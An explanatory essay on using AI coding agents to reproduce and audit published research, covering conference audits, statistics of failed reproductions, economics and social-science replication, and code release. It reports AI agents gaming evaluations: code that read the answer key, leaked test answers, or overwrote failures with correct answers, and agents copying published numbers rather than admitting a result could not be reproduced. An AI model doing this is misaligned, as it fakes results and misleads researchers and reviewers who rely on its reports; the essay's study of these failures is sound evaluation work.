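When the referees ran out of credit and stopped work, the journal's editor, also an agent, read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it found a serious mismatch between the code and the claims in each. One program checked answers by looking them up in the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and a third overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent audited its own submission, found leaked test answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, the submission's accuracy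 fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

A guest editor later turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the submitted data. The major criticisms overturned a paper's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and the minor ones in 24 of 120. Without the scripts, an author would not have known which criticisms changed the main conclusion.

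The agents were less reliable when they had to interpret a number. In one case they plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a service returns when it receives too many requests, as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. This was a mistake rather than a fabrication. Because the numbers in such a plot can match the log perfectly, only someone who asked what the log entries meant would have found the mistake.

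Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research, but this finding calls for some caution. Two Gemini models compared 202 agent papers with human ones from the text alone, and all 21 text-only judges tested in the study failed a basic check involving scrambled words. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured replication process. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

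### A toy-scale reproduction

Some false successes involve no concealment. In the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, participants used agents to test the conference's papers. One public logbook from the challenge concerns a method for language models that read very long texts. To save memory, the method processes a text in segments, in the same way during training and use. One of the paper's claims is that the method needs about one sixth of the usual peak memory to read an input of 128,000 tokens.

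The experiment in the logbook is a different one. Its author asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model, for two answers to each of ten problems from MATH-500, a collection of mathematics questions. The model solved three problems on the first attempt and no more on the second. The experiment used no long texts or segments and did not measure memory.

In the logbook, four of the paper's six claims are labelled "inconclusive" and the other two, including the memory claim, are labelled "toy". The results are described as "directionally consistent" with both toy claims, and the same paragraph of evidence is given for each. But the results could neither support nor contradict the memory claim, because the number of mathematics problems solved, whether three or nine, has no bearing on it. Testing the memory claim requires hardware measurements, which is the reason given for marking another claim,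 about memory and speed, as inconclusive.

"Toy" suggests that the experiment was a small version of the paper's. A real small version could have run a small open-weight model with and without segments on texts of a few lengths and recorded the peak memory each time. Even at a hundredth of the scale, the results could have supported or weakened the claim. The logbook's author is open about what they did, so this is not fabrication. The mistake is in the verdict, and a reader who checks only that the reported numbers came from a real run would miss it.

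Scoring rules can encourage such verdicts. The logbook estimates that a toy-scale test earns one point and a verified claim two, so two irrelevant tests would earn as much as one real reproduction. Salunkhe and colleagues report that the organisers told their LLM judge not to trust participants' assessments of their own work, and rechecked every claimed refutation. If they did not recheck successes as thoroughly, false successes were more likely to go undetected than false refutations.

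### What the remedies miss

Provenance records are a good defence against numbers that no run produced. *Scientist One* is a research system that must trace every claim in its papers to the evidence behind it, and Hans and Bilionis similarly require an evidence bundle for each target. In the study of 936 agents, a ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files, and audits that recomputed headline findings from those files reproduced every claim they tested. But a ledger would not have caught the program that looked up the answer key, because that program also wrote output files and the entry for its score would have been accurate. A record can reveal unequal tuning only if it includes the discarded runs for both the baseline and the new method.

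File fingerprints, or hashes, detect only exact copies of the paper's figures. Resaving an image in another format changes its hash, and hashes can't detect an agent typing 92% into a table because no file is copied. Hans and Bilionis saw no altered copies in their twelve runs, so this weakness may matter more when an agent has a strong incentive to pass.

RECLAIM's grader goes further by treating the agent's report as unverified claims. It compares each run's data and settings with those of the target experiment. When the logs leave doubt about a score, it writes its own script to recompute it from the saved outputs. The grade is zero if the agent copied the number from the paper, wrote it into the code as a constant, or measured something else instead of the target. Under that last rule, the toy-scale logbook would have scored nothing for its memory claim. But the grader never reruns the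 reproduction, so it depends on the saved outputs being genuine.

A distrustful checker can also raise false alarms. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examines an audit that used Claude Opus 5.5 to find 872 "major errors" in detailed checks of 659 astrophysics papers. The astrophysicist Paul Torrey looked at a few of the errors in papers he knew. The first on the list concerned a claim that simulations matched observations. Torrey had co-written a paper criticising that claim, but he considered it generous wording with evidence behind it, not an error. A few examples are not enough to estimate the audit's error rate, but they show why a checker's objections should also be verified.

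Automated checkers are improving quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured the share of known error types that they detect in papers evaluating public policies. This share rose from about 30% with the first reasoning models to 99% with Codex 5.6 Sol in July 2026. Each paper in that test had a single error, and the study measured false alarms with a different model. The result suggests that a strong checker will now miss few errors of known types, but a user still needs to know how many of its warnings are false.

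The easiest remedy is to check one component against a published number before building the rest. An agent working on the leaf paper would first run the standard method and confirm that it reaches about 88%. A result of 84% would indicate an error in the baseline, the data or the evaluation that could inflate the new method's apparent gain by four points. The check does not help when the paper gives no number for a component, and it cannot detect a simplification of the new method itself. If the original researchers never tuned the standard method properly, an agent that matches their 88% also reproduces their unfair comparison.

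## What a failed reproduction shows about a paper

When an agent's run misses the published number, it is tempting to reason as follows. The agent carried out the method faithfully, and its result differs from the published one by more than chance can explain, so the published claim is doubtful. Each step can go wrong. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, write the result of an attempt as a sum that keeps the possible causes apart:

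Y = μ + D + ε

The measured result of a reproduction can be written as Y = μ + D + ε, where μ is the average result that faithful runs would give, D is the shift caused by departures from the method, such as using the wrong version of a dataset, and ε is chance variation that averages out to zero. The argument against the paper holds only if D is zero and ε can't explain the gap between Y and the published number, which is itself a single noisy observation.

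Repeating a run reduces the uncertainty from random variation but doesn't correct errors in the implementation. If an agent's code wrongly counts padding tokens in the average loss, ten runs will all contain the same error, and their close agreement will make the wrong result look well established.

### Chance, unfaithful code and the wrong claim

Chance is the easiest of these to check. Suppose a team runs the leaf-disease program five times and gets an average accuracy of 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If the variation is roughly normal, a sixth faithful run should fall within this margin of the average 95% of the time:

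2.776 × 0.8 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 2.4 points

The multiplier is larger than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. The published 92% lies between 87.6% and 92.4%, so these runs do not contradict it. If the five runs had averaged 89%, the range would have ended at 91.4%, below the published figure. Wang and colleagues use this rule with a minimum margin of 1% of the average.

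Five people, working on separate servers with help from coding agents, tried to rerun the experiments behind 1,463 results in the main tables of 36 ICML 2026 Spotlight papers with released code. The published number was compatible with the five reruns for 70.3% of the results and incompatible for 12.5%. Missing files, broken dependencies or defects in the code blocked another 12.7%, and the remaining 4.4% needed too much computing power or access to restricted resources.

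The team then gave four language models the 1,029 results that people had managed to reproduce. The agents reproduced an average of 76.4% of them using the authors' original code. Since people had already matched these numbers, the failures are not evidence against the papers. In another set of attempts, the agents received repaired code, installation instructions, scripts for launching each experiment and a guide to the choices the paper left open. Their success rate rose to 92.6%, so about two thirds of the failures disappeared without any change to the papers' claims. Some of the remaining misses may be chance, because a 95% range excludes up to one faithful run in twenty.

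A paper's claim may be true even if a faithful run produces clearly different numbers. Wang and colleagues count a score as incompatible if it is too far from the reference in either direction, so a leaf program that reached 95% would fail their test for scoring too high. Few readers would take that as evidence against the training method. They also tested each paper's own method but not the baselines, although most claims are about the difference between the two. Their 12.5% is a rate of mismatched numbers, and the rate of false claims could be higher or lower.

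### What one failure is worth

How much a failed reproduction should raise our doubts about a paper depends mainly on how often the agent fails when the paper is sound. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 published claims are unsound, and that an agent confirms 2% of the unsound claims and 41% of the sound ones. The 41% figure was the best rate on RECLAIM for papers with everything released.

The agent will then fail on 196 of the 200 unsound claims and on 472 of the 800 sound ones. Of its 668 failures, 29% concern unsound claims. Before the attempt, a reader would have put the chance that a given claim is unsound at 20%, so the failure has raised it by only nine points. Other agents give very different answers:

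| Share of sound claims the agent confirms | Chance that the claim is unsound after one failure | Chance that it is unsound after one success |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 22% | 3% |
| 41% | 29% | 1% |
| 76% | 51% | 0.7% |
| 95% | 83% | 0.5% |

The 15% is RECLAIM's best rate for papers without code, and the 76% is the rate that Wang and colleagues measured on original code. No agent has yet reached 95% in a test on newly published papers. The table uses the general rule that a failure multiplies the odds that a claim is unsound by 0.98 / (1 − s), where s is the share of sound claims that the agent confirms. This factor is 1.66 for the 41% agent and 19.6 for the 95% agent.

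The 41% figure needs a small correction because Salunkhe and colleagues measured it over all the papers in a tier, including any unsound ones. If a fifth of the papers were unsound, the agent must have confirmed about 51% of the sound ones, and a failure would raise the probability that a paper is unsound from 20% to 33%. Wang and colleagues' figure doesn't need this correction, because they had people verify the results first.

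A confirmed success lowers the doubt to about 1% even when the agent is mediocre, but this depends heavily on the assumption that the agent confirms only 2% of unsound claims. The actual rate could be higher, because rerunning faulty code usually reproduces the faulty number. If it were 20%, a success by the 41% agent would leave the doubt at 11%.

The calculation also treats all failures alike, though some are much weaker evidence than others. An agent that can't install the software would fail even if the claim were sound, so its failure should leave the doubt at about 20%. Such failures are common. In Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, an agent had up to 30 minutes to check each of 133 figures and tables from the 36 papers at the STAI-X 2026 conference. In 85 cases it produced no fresh result, but for 68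 of these a second agent saw no reason to ask the authors for anything. Usually the experiment was too long for the time limit, or the authors had already declared what their release could not reproduce. Three of the 48 checks that did produce a result led to a request, because the output was incomplete or didn't match the paper.

### Three audits of conference papers

Three large audits in 2026 reported high rates of failure or discrepancy. These figures are better interpreted alongside the table above, though the press treated some of them as a measure of how much published AI research is wrong.

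The largest such effort was the ICML 2026 challenge, which Hugging Face and alphaXiv ran for 19 days in July and August. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants used coding agents to produce 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. In total, 266 papers were fully reproduced. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

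The word "contested" suggests that those 242 are among the papers with a falsified or contested claim. If so, they make up almost half of that group. An unnamed commenter on a post by ProCreations, the leaderboard runner-up, recounted the public data and found 405 claims with both a "verified" and a "falsified" verdict. For 142 of ProCreations' 267 falsifications, another participant had recorded the identically worded claim as verified in their logbook.

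One of these conflicts concerned a mathematical result that was supposed to hold for a range of values up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested the endpoint in 60 cases and found that the result failed there. Another participant tested four values between 0.1 and 0.5, found that it held, and attributed a miss at 0.66 to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because each had evidence for what it had tested. The commenter concluded that "the verdict field describes the logbook, not the paper". The two tests do not deserve equal weight, though. If the endpoint calculation is right, it refutes the result as stated, however many other values work, although most of the result might survive if the endpoint were excluded. A single case could not refute a claim about average accuracy.

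The conditions of the challenge also favoured quick verdicts. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants who asked. ProCreations filed 352 counted logbooks, or more than 18 a day. By the commenter's account, a falsified claim earned as many points as a verified one, and an inconclusive result earned none. This scoring gave participants no reason to favour agreeing with a paper, but it discouraged them from reporting an inconclusive result, which is often the right verdict when an agent cannot tell whether a failure is its own fault.

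Hugging Face's guide for agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, also let participants replace a paper's language model with a similar open one if the model was not the paper's contribution and the logbook recorded the change. Such a run did not need the "toy" label. If it failed, the reason might just be that the effect depended on the original model.

The absence of a verified claim is also weak evidence against a paper, since some logbooks never tested the paper's method. JIghomena, the participant behind the toy-scale logbook on long texts, used almost the same mathematics test on a paper about PipeSD, which divides a language model's work between a device and the cloud.

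Some of the falsifications held up. Abid lists a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function that differed between the theory and the code, and counterexamples that appear only in runs longer than the original experiments. In another case, padding tokens had distorted an evaluation, the same kind of fault as in the averaging example. Others failed on review. Dong and colleagues describe a falsification that the organisers withdrew because the agent had compared running times in different units.

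### The SAI audit and its costs

SAI, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, used agents to audit all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML 2026, about 0.7% of submissions. The agents reproduced more than 40% of a paper's checkable claims for 34 papers, and more than 80% for only eight.

Press reports compare these numbers with different totals. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, uses the 105 papers with a completed reproduction, while 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, uses the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. The share of papers above the 80% mark is 8% with the first total and 9% with the second, so the choice makes little difference.

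What counts as a failure matters much more. The median paper scored 28 to 30% when experiments that the agents never started, stopped early or could not fit on their hardware were counted as failures, and 42 to 50% when they were excluded. The agents reproduced 40% of the claims or fewer in 58 of the 92 papers. 程's article says these papers could no longer be reproduced, but a sound paper with an expensive experiment could also score this low. The article adds that a failed reproduction is not evidence of fraud.

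Wang and colleagues also reran experiments from ICML 2026 papers. Where people got the experiment to run, about 85% of the published numbers were compatible with the results. This figure and SAI's measure different things, because Wang and colleagues chose papers with usable code and checked single numbers, while SAI checked several kinds of claims in a more selective group of papers. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that many of SAI's failures came from the agents or from incomplete releases.

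Cost explains many of the unfinished experiments. SAI estimated the cost of rerunning each paper in full at Google Cloud's list prices. The median was about $8,900, 17 of the 105 papers would have cost more than $100,000, and the most expensive came to nearly $2.2 million. A $20 credit covers about 0.2% of the median. For papers like these, a cheap attempt usually has to test a smaller version of the claim, and a result that fails at small scale may still hold at the original scale.

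Some of SAI's findings don't depend on rerunning anything. One paper stated that its method trains 0.77% of the base model's parameters, but the released weights showed that it had trained 6.31%, about eight times as many. Another included a table of reliability scores from a judge model, but its repository contained neither that model nor a script to produce the table. Four papers relied on models that their providers have since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments, whether or not the claims are right.

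Only 104 of the 168 papers had public code. Nobody could find discrepancies like these in the other 64, so ranking papers by the number of faults found would favor those without public code.

### Finding a fault instead of a mismatch

The third audit, *AuditOwl*, looked directly for discrepancies like the 0.77% figure. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues randomly sampled 100 empirical papers and could retrieve code for 87. An agent compared each paper's claims with its code, and a second pass tried to refute the findings. The system reported 609 discrepancies, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 as medium or high severity. It located the code behind every result it traced for only 8% of papers.

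Eleven machine-learning researchers then rated 120 of the findings. They judged 1.7% to be incorrect, and 10.0% to be either incorrect or trivial. The challenge's falsifications were far less reliable, at least where two logbooks conflict. A likely reason is that each finding cites specific lines of code and a specific passage in the paper, and about half include a small program that tests the finding. A person can confirm or reject such a finding in minutes. When an agent reports only that it got 87% instead of 92%, a person has to search the whole reimplementation for the cause.

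These low error rates apply to the discrepancies, which are mostly missing code and differences between the text and the program. They don't measure how many of the papers' conclusions are wrong. For example, 程 describes a separate checker, based on GPT-5, that reported at least one objective error in 99.2% of the AI papers it examined, but errors serious enough to affect how readers interpret the results in only 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 24% of the ICLR papers. Its precision was 83%, so about one in six reported errors was false, and it missed roughly 40% of the real ones.

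Finding a specific fault in a paper's code is much stronger evidence against its claim than failing to reproduce a number. Agents often fail to reproduce sound results, but if the claim were sound, an agent would rarely find that a script reports the wrong quantity and that correcting it removes the effect. Checking that the effect disappears is important, because many real bugs don't change a paper's conclusion.

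### What the authors answer

A paper's authors can often say within a day whether a discrepancy is real, so STAI-X involved them in its audit. Before the agent began, authors filled in a checklist that named the command for each figure or table, the expected running time and any part of the result that the release could not reproduce. After human review, the organisers sent authors 20 requests about ten papers. Fourteen concerned missing code, and nine of those were about a single paper.

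All ten teams updated their code. Four added data, five explained what their materials could reproduce or how to read the output, and two revised the manuscript. In one response, the authors supplied the missing calculation of how often a method's intervals contain the true value and explained how they built the intervals. The organisers eventually closed all 20 requests. They had some leverage because a paper with an open request could not appear in the proceedings.

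A request can be closed even if the result hasn't been reproduced. The agent recommended closing six requests once the missing code had arrived, though nobody could run the full experiments. In another case, it had reported a calculation as missing because the script named in the checklist did not contain it. A reviewer found the calculation elsewhere in the repository and withdrew the complaint. Without the reviewer, the agent's failure to find a file would have been counted as a fault in the paper.

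After the ICML challenge, authors confirmed several of the findings the organisers sent them and began to correct their papers. These replies are stronger evidence than the 23%, because the authors had reason to defend their results and could check the agents' work against their own records. But the replies came only from authors the organisers contacted, so they do not show what share of all the falsifications was right.

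For older results, there may be nobody left to ask. 程 describes a theoretical chemist named Pios at Zhejiang Lab, whose AI model predicted a boiling point that conflicted with a database compiled 75 years earlier. Pios could not tell from the conflict alone which was wrong. He assumed it was the model and checked that first, but when he traced the database entry back to the original literature, he found that the prediction was right and the database was wrong.

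### Whether a second failure adds anything

Repeated failures by the 41% agent strengthen the evidence only slowly. Under the same assumptions as before, two independent failures would raise the chance that a claim is unsound from 20% to about 41%. It would take six to reach the 83% or so that follows from a single failure by the 95% agent.

This result depends mainly on the two runs being independent. If a misleading sentence in the paper causes the second run to repeat every mistake of the first, the second failure was certain once the first had happened, and the doubt stays at 29%.

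Real cases will lie somewhere in between. If half of all sound papers leave out a detail that this agent can never guess, and it succeeds on 82% of the others, its overall success rate is still 41%. But two failures now raise the probability that a paper is unsound only to 32%, and further failures can never raise it above one third, because a sound paper with a missing detail would produce them just as reliably as an unsound one.

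Benchmark results suggest that agents fail many of the same tasks. Experts completed all 71 of the PAPERBENCHX tasks that every agent failed, so even ten failures in a row by agents would not prove that a paper can't be reproduced. In FrontierCS 2, all twelve agents failed the same 16 of the 48 tasks, which is more than independent failures would explain. The best agent passed 28, so if failures were independent and each of the other agents passed only a tenth of the tasks, about six would be left that no agent passed.

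These tasks are difficult, so the agents may have failed each one for different reasons. Even so, a second agent's failure probably adds little evidence that a claim is unsound, because a task that is too hard for one current agent is likely to be too hard for another.

Repeated runs of a single agent do vary, however. *VERITAS* (2026) reports on a system of agents that tests medical hypotheses using scans. The system ran each of two analyses 100 times. The easy one compared how well the heart pumps blood in two groups, and the verdict was right every time. The hard one examined the survival of patients with brain tumours, adjusting for other factors. Only 68 of its runs finished, and the verdict accuracy was 37.7%, though the most common verdict was still correct. Repeating an analysis can therefore reveal instability that a single run would not show.

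Dong and colleagues repeated their audit three times on the ten papers that had received requests. The agent judged that the authors needed to act on 22, 25 and 21 of the 39 figures and tables. These similar totals don't show that the agent picked the same items each time, and even runs that agree can all miss the same problem. For one table, the authors' checklist said to assemble the numbers from saved results, and all three runs did so without looking further. When the researchers repeated the audit with a blank checklist, one run traced the table back to the code that had generated the data and found that the code used a different threshold from the one in the paper.

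The five people in Wang and colleagues' study were more independent than most. They worked on separate servers, could not use each other's scripts or measurements, and had to decide how many times to repeat an experiment before seeing any scores. But all five started from the same release of the authors' code. A bug in that release that was absent from the version used for the paper could have shifted all five results in the same direction, making them clearly disagree with the paper even if the paper was sound.

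A second attempt is most useful when it changes whatever could have misled the first. Using a different model helps if the first one misunderstood the method, but not if the paper leaves out a detail. In that case, the second attempt needs more information, such as the authors' answer to a question. If the first attempt used the released code, the second might work from the paper's text alone, so that a bug in the code can't affect both.

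Such variety can also lead to unnecessary requests. The blank checklists helped the agent spot the wrong threshold, but without the authors' explanations it asked for action in 72% of its assessments, compared with 58% when it had the completed checklists. Some of the additional requests would have sent authors looking for faults they had already explained.

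## What cheap reimplementation changes in research practice

An attempt to reproduce a paper cost about $12 on average in RECLAIM, which is cheap enough to repeat. At that price, journals could check every paper they publish. Researchers could also repair old software that nobody has had time to maintain. Secrecy might no longer protect developers who keep their code private, and authors might stop releasing code that any reader's agent can rebuild. That last change would make papers harder to check, because most of the checking that agents do well starts from released code.

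### Checking every paper

Checking a paper is cheap only if its experiments are cheap to run. SAI estimates that rerunning a leading machine-learning paper in full usually costs thousands of dollars. Many analyses in economics and the social sciences, however, run on an ordinary computer, and leading journals in economics and political science require authors to post a replication package with their data and code. According to *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026), the remaining obstacle is the labour of running packages that differ in software, folder structure, naming and documentation.

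Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran a language-model workflow on 4,452 packages, all they could download for articles published since 2000 in five leading economics journals. Earlier large studies of reproducibility covered dozens or hundreds of articles. The workflow reruns each article's calculations and flags any discrepancy with the published findings. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their online appendices.

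A flag means that the workflow's result differs from the published one. The cause could be a misprint in an appendix, a different package version from the one the authors used, an error that overturns the main finding, or a mistake by the workflow. Schwartz and colleagues use the reproduction step partly to check whether the workflow interprets the original code correctly. They correct the workflow as they learn from individual cases, then apply each correction to the whole collection. The count is therefore provisional, especially for appendices, where less of the computing is finished.

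Counting flagged articles also makes a small error rate look large. Suppose an article reports 200 numbers, all of them right, and a checker wrongly flags one number in 200, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false flag is:

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

This checker is right about 99.5% of the numbers but still flags almost two thirds of the sound articles. The accuracy rate is invented, so the example does not show that most of the 3,460 flags are false. To learn how many of the flagged articles are faulty, people would have to check the flags, as Iversen and colleagues did with a sample of AuditOwl's findings. At half an hour per article, checking all of them would take 1,730 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

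The workflow also tests how fragile the published estimates are. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%, enough to double it or reverse its sign. Other economists had proposed this kind of test and demonstrated it on nine articles. This is less alarming than it sounds, because an article may report many estimates, and one close to zero can double after a tiny absolute change. Still, referees would rarely have time to run such a test by hand. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which sells language models, though the company did not endorse the results.

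In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested how far a journal could trust an agent to rerun a package. They used 54 papers from political science, sociology, psychology and communication, ran each paper's code by hand three times, and kept only results that came out the same each time. The full set of 221 tasks included ten that nobody could complete because data or code was missing, and the right answer to those was to say so.

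Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and every task right for 78.0% of the papers. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1% and 35.8%. Codex gave no answer on 17.8% of tasks, often because a software package was missing or the code referred to a folder on the original author's computer. The gap may have narrowed since, because Codex came close to a perfect score on CORE-Bench with the newer GPT-5.4.

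People who take papers as they find them do worse than Claude Code did here. The Institute for Replication, a research network, organised 67 teams to reproduce 64 articles that the journal Psychological Science published in 2024 and 2025. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, report the outcomes:

| Starting point | Fully reproducible | Partly reproducible | Not reproducible |
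|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' final analysis dataset | 58.2% | 32.8% | 9.0% |
| The raw data | 28.4% | 34.3% | 37.3% |

The two studies don't show that agents are better than people at this, since Alizadeh and colleagues had already removed the packages that failed. The table is more useful as a warning about the limits of a routine check. The teams struggled mainly to work out what the authors had done before the final analysis, such as which participants they excluded and how they constructed their variables. An agent could rerun the final script perfectly and miss an error in any of those steps.

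A routine checker must also report when a result cannot be reproduced. In the main test, Claude Code and Codex worked from the data and code without the paper, and both recognised all ten impossible tasks. When Alizadeh and colleagues added the paper, accuracy over all tasks rose slightly, but on the impossible tasks it fell from 100% to 63.3% for Claude Code and to 90% for Codex. The agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that data or code was missing.

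In another test, the agents had the paper and a prompt that encouraged them to try "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results closest to the published ones. Accuracy on the impossible tasks was 70% for Claude Code and 60% for Codex. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the decline to the prompt, but Claude Code had already scored 63.3% with the paper and an ordinary prompt, so access to the paper is enough to explain its decline. Only Codex seems to have done worse because of the new prompt, and even that is uncertain because each percentage is based on ten tasks with three attempts each.

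A journal could avoid much of this problem by having the agent produce its results before it sees the published numbers, then using an ordinary program to compare the two. Running the check before publication would also help, because the agent could not recall or look up the results of an unpublished manuscript. Claude Code and Codex may have recalled or looked up some answers when tested on 28 social-science projects from CORE-Bench. Both answered every question correctly when titles and authors' names were visible, but accuracy fell to 88.9% for Claude Code and 76.5% for Codex when Alizadeh and colleagues removed those details.

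### Whether authors still need to release code

If agents can rebuild a program from the paper, requiring authors to release their code may seem unnecessary. Raff and Farris already preferred independent rebuilding to released code. One objection was that each attempt could take a person weeks, and agents remove much of that objection.

In finance, Muravyev worked on this scale without the authors' packages. In a 2026 study cited by Schwartz and colleagues, he used a language-model pipeline to reconstruct the main results of 1,328 articles from the underlying databases. He then estimated 1,005 of them again on data from after the original sample period, which goes beyond reproduction to replication. Finance is a favourable case, however, because many of its papers draw on the same few databases, and a pipeline can reuse information about them across papers.

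Elsewhere, agents still do much worse when the code is missing, as they did in both RECLAIM and AutoExperiment, though neither test included the strongest models of late 2026.

Better models will not close the whole gap, because some of the missing information is not in the paper. The teams in the Psychological Science project knew how such studies work, and more than a third of their attempts from raw data still failed. A stronger agent can think of more rules for excluding participants, but it can find out which one the authors used only by trying them against the published result.

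That strategy becomes less reliable as the number of open choices grows. If a paper leaves five choices open, with two reasonable options for each, 32 different programs fit the text. Suppose one of them is the authors' own, and each of the other 31 has a one in ten chance of matching the published number within the accepted tolerance. About three wrong programs will then match along with the right one. With the authors' code, a researcher could settle all five choices in minutes.

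Released code also gives a field a common point of comparison. Suppose ten laboratories want to compare their new methods with the leaf-disease method, and each has an agent rebuild it from the paper. One agent might average the loss over images and another over batches, so the ten papers would report different scores for what they all call the same method. A laboratory that wanted its own method to look good could compare it with the weakest rebuild.

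Agents have made released code more valuable, because they can improve it as well as check it. Schwartz and colleagues used their workflow to look for faster ways to do each article's calculations. In 1,535 articles it found what they call "reimplementations", which are standard programming improvements to the existing calculation, such as compiling slow code. In 1,324 it found "reformulations", which replace the calculation itself, for instance by using an exact formula instead of an approximation. Together these made a calculation more than ten times faster in 496 articles, with similar or greater accuracy.

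For 923 articles, the workflow also developed an extension, which is a new analysis that fits the original article's aims and assumptions. Economists will have to judge how many of these extensions are interesting. All of this work began with a replication package, and without the original calculation there would have been no convenient way to confirm that a faster version was right.

The useful part of Raff and Farris's argument requires authors to withhold their code only from the checker. A conference could collect the code at submission, have its agent implement the paper from the text alone, and compare the two programs' results. If the results differed, a reviewer could trace the cause in the way Donoho and his co-authors recommended. The best time for this test is before publication, because no model can have trained on the code yet.

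A rule that requires code release mainly burdens authors who have a reason to keep their code private, and agents may be weakening that reason.

### Withholding code as protection

Some developers publish a paper about a tool but hold back the code, data or parts of the method. The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that developers in biology may do this to protect a product or to limit misuse. Both aims depend on outsiders being unable to rebuild the tool from what is public.

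In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with a range of coding agents. Each agent received training data and a limited description of a published biological AI tool, with the amount of information varying between conditions. It had to rebuild the tool without internet access and within a fixed limit on time and computing power. The evaluators scored the rebuilt tool by its performance on data the agent had not seen. The agents showed substantial ability to reproduce some tools but limited ability with a highly complex one.

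Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that developers need to be increasingly careful about what they publish. Their results support the narrower claim that withholding code alone is weak protection when the description and data are available. The results are less informative about developers who also keep their data private, because the agents received training data. The team also found moderate evidence consistent with memorisation, which varied between agents. An agent may have partly memorised a tool's public code, which is impossible for code that has never left a company, so success with public tools may overstate the risk to secret ones.

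A developer can't take back what it has published, and a description with too little detail for this year's agents to implement may be enough for next year's. A developer who relies on secrecy therefore has to judge what future agents could do with the text.

The details that let a reviewer reproduce a result also let a competitor copy the method, and better agents will make this conflict worse. Developers who respond by writing vaguer papers will make their claims harder to check. One compromise is managed access, in which a developer gives the full materials only to approved people. If those people include independent reviewers, someone outside the company can still confirm the published result. Most research software contains nothing that needs protecting, and the more common problem is public code that no longer works.

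### Repairing old research software

Many scientific tools began as code for a single paper before a whole field came to rely on them, often without funding for maintenance. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a field report by OpenAI staff and outside scientists (Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues), cites a study of more than 9,000 published R scripts. In a clean installation, 74% failed on the first run, and 56% still failed after automated cleaning. The field report describes eight projects, mostly in biology, in which agents repaired, sped up or rewrote existing tools.

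One project updated MHCflurry, a program that predicts which protein fragments the body is likely to display to its immune cells. Agents helped its developers replace an ageing machine-learning library with a newer one, which meant changing nearly 10,000 lines in about 130 files. The trained weights from earlier releases still loaded, and the predictions matched the old ones within small tolerances.

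Another project, RustQC, replaced 15 programs that check the quality of genetic sequencing data with one that reads the data only once. On a large dataset, the total running time fell from 15 hours 34 minutes to just under 15 minutes. The longer time is for running the programs one after another, so a laboratory that runs several at once would save less waiting time.

Agents did best in these projects when they could check their work against a reliable reference, such as the output of the original program. Reimplementing a paper is harder because the agent has only a description and a few published numbers. When contributors to one project asked for statistical features that the original program lacked, the first versions gave plausible averages, but closer tests revealed defects.

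Even with a reference to check against, the last few discrepancies can take the most work. A rewrite of STAR, a program that matches fragments of genetic sequence (reads) to their places in a genome, agreed with the original on about 99.8% of 10,000 yeast reads. If the same rate held for the 186 million reads in the RustQC test, about 340,000 would differ. Yeast is also an easy case, because few of its genes have the interruptions that make human reads hard to match. In a third project, changes to a genome-assembly program cut running time by 25.1% on synthetic data but only 14.7% on real human reads.

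The tests can be wrong. In one project, a faulty test reported a problem that did not exist, and the agent changed a sound part of the program in response. In seven of the eight projects, people put most of their effort into deciding what counted as correct and investigating differences. The exception was a set of small changes to a program that simulates sequencing data, where the agent could confirm that the output was byte-for-byte identical.

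All eight projects used Codex, which OpenAI sells, and three also used Claude Code. OpenAI employees contributed to three of the case studies. The report's editors collected the cases after the work was done, so the cases show what a skilled team can achieve with agents but not how often such projects succeed. The editors also did not repeat every measurement.

Their estimates of savings are weaker still. They calculate that modernisation could save $6,000 to $49,000 worth of researchers' time per 1,000 attempts to reuse research software. The calculation assumes that agents would prevent a quarter to a half of the failures, a share nobody has measured, and it leaves out the cost of making and checking the repairs.

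The report's warning about maintenance is more persuasive, because it runs against OpenAI's commercial interest. Few people attempt a rewrite that takes months, but if it takes days, a field may end up with several versions of the same tool, each with a few users and none tested thoroughly enough for serious work. Mature programs also contain undocumented behaviour that other software depends on, and a translation can lose it without anyone noticing. In its announcement of the report, *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), OpenAI concedes that without a clear owner "today's modern rewrite can become tomorrow's abandoned code".

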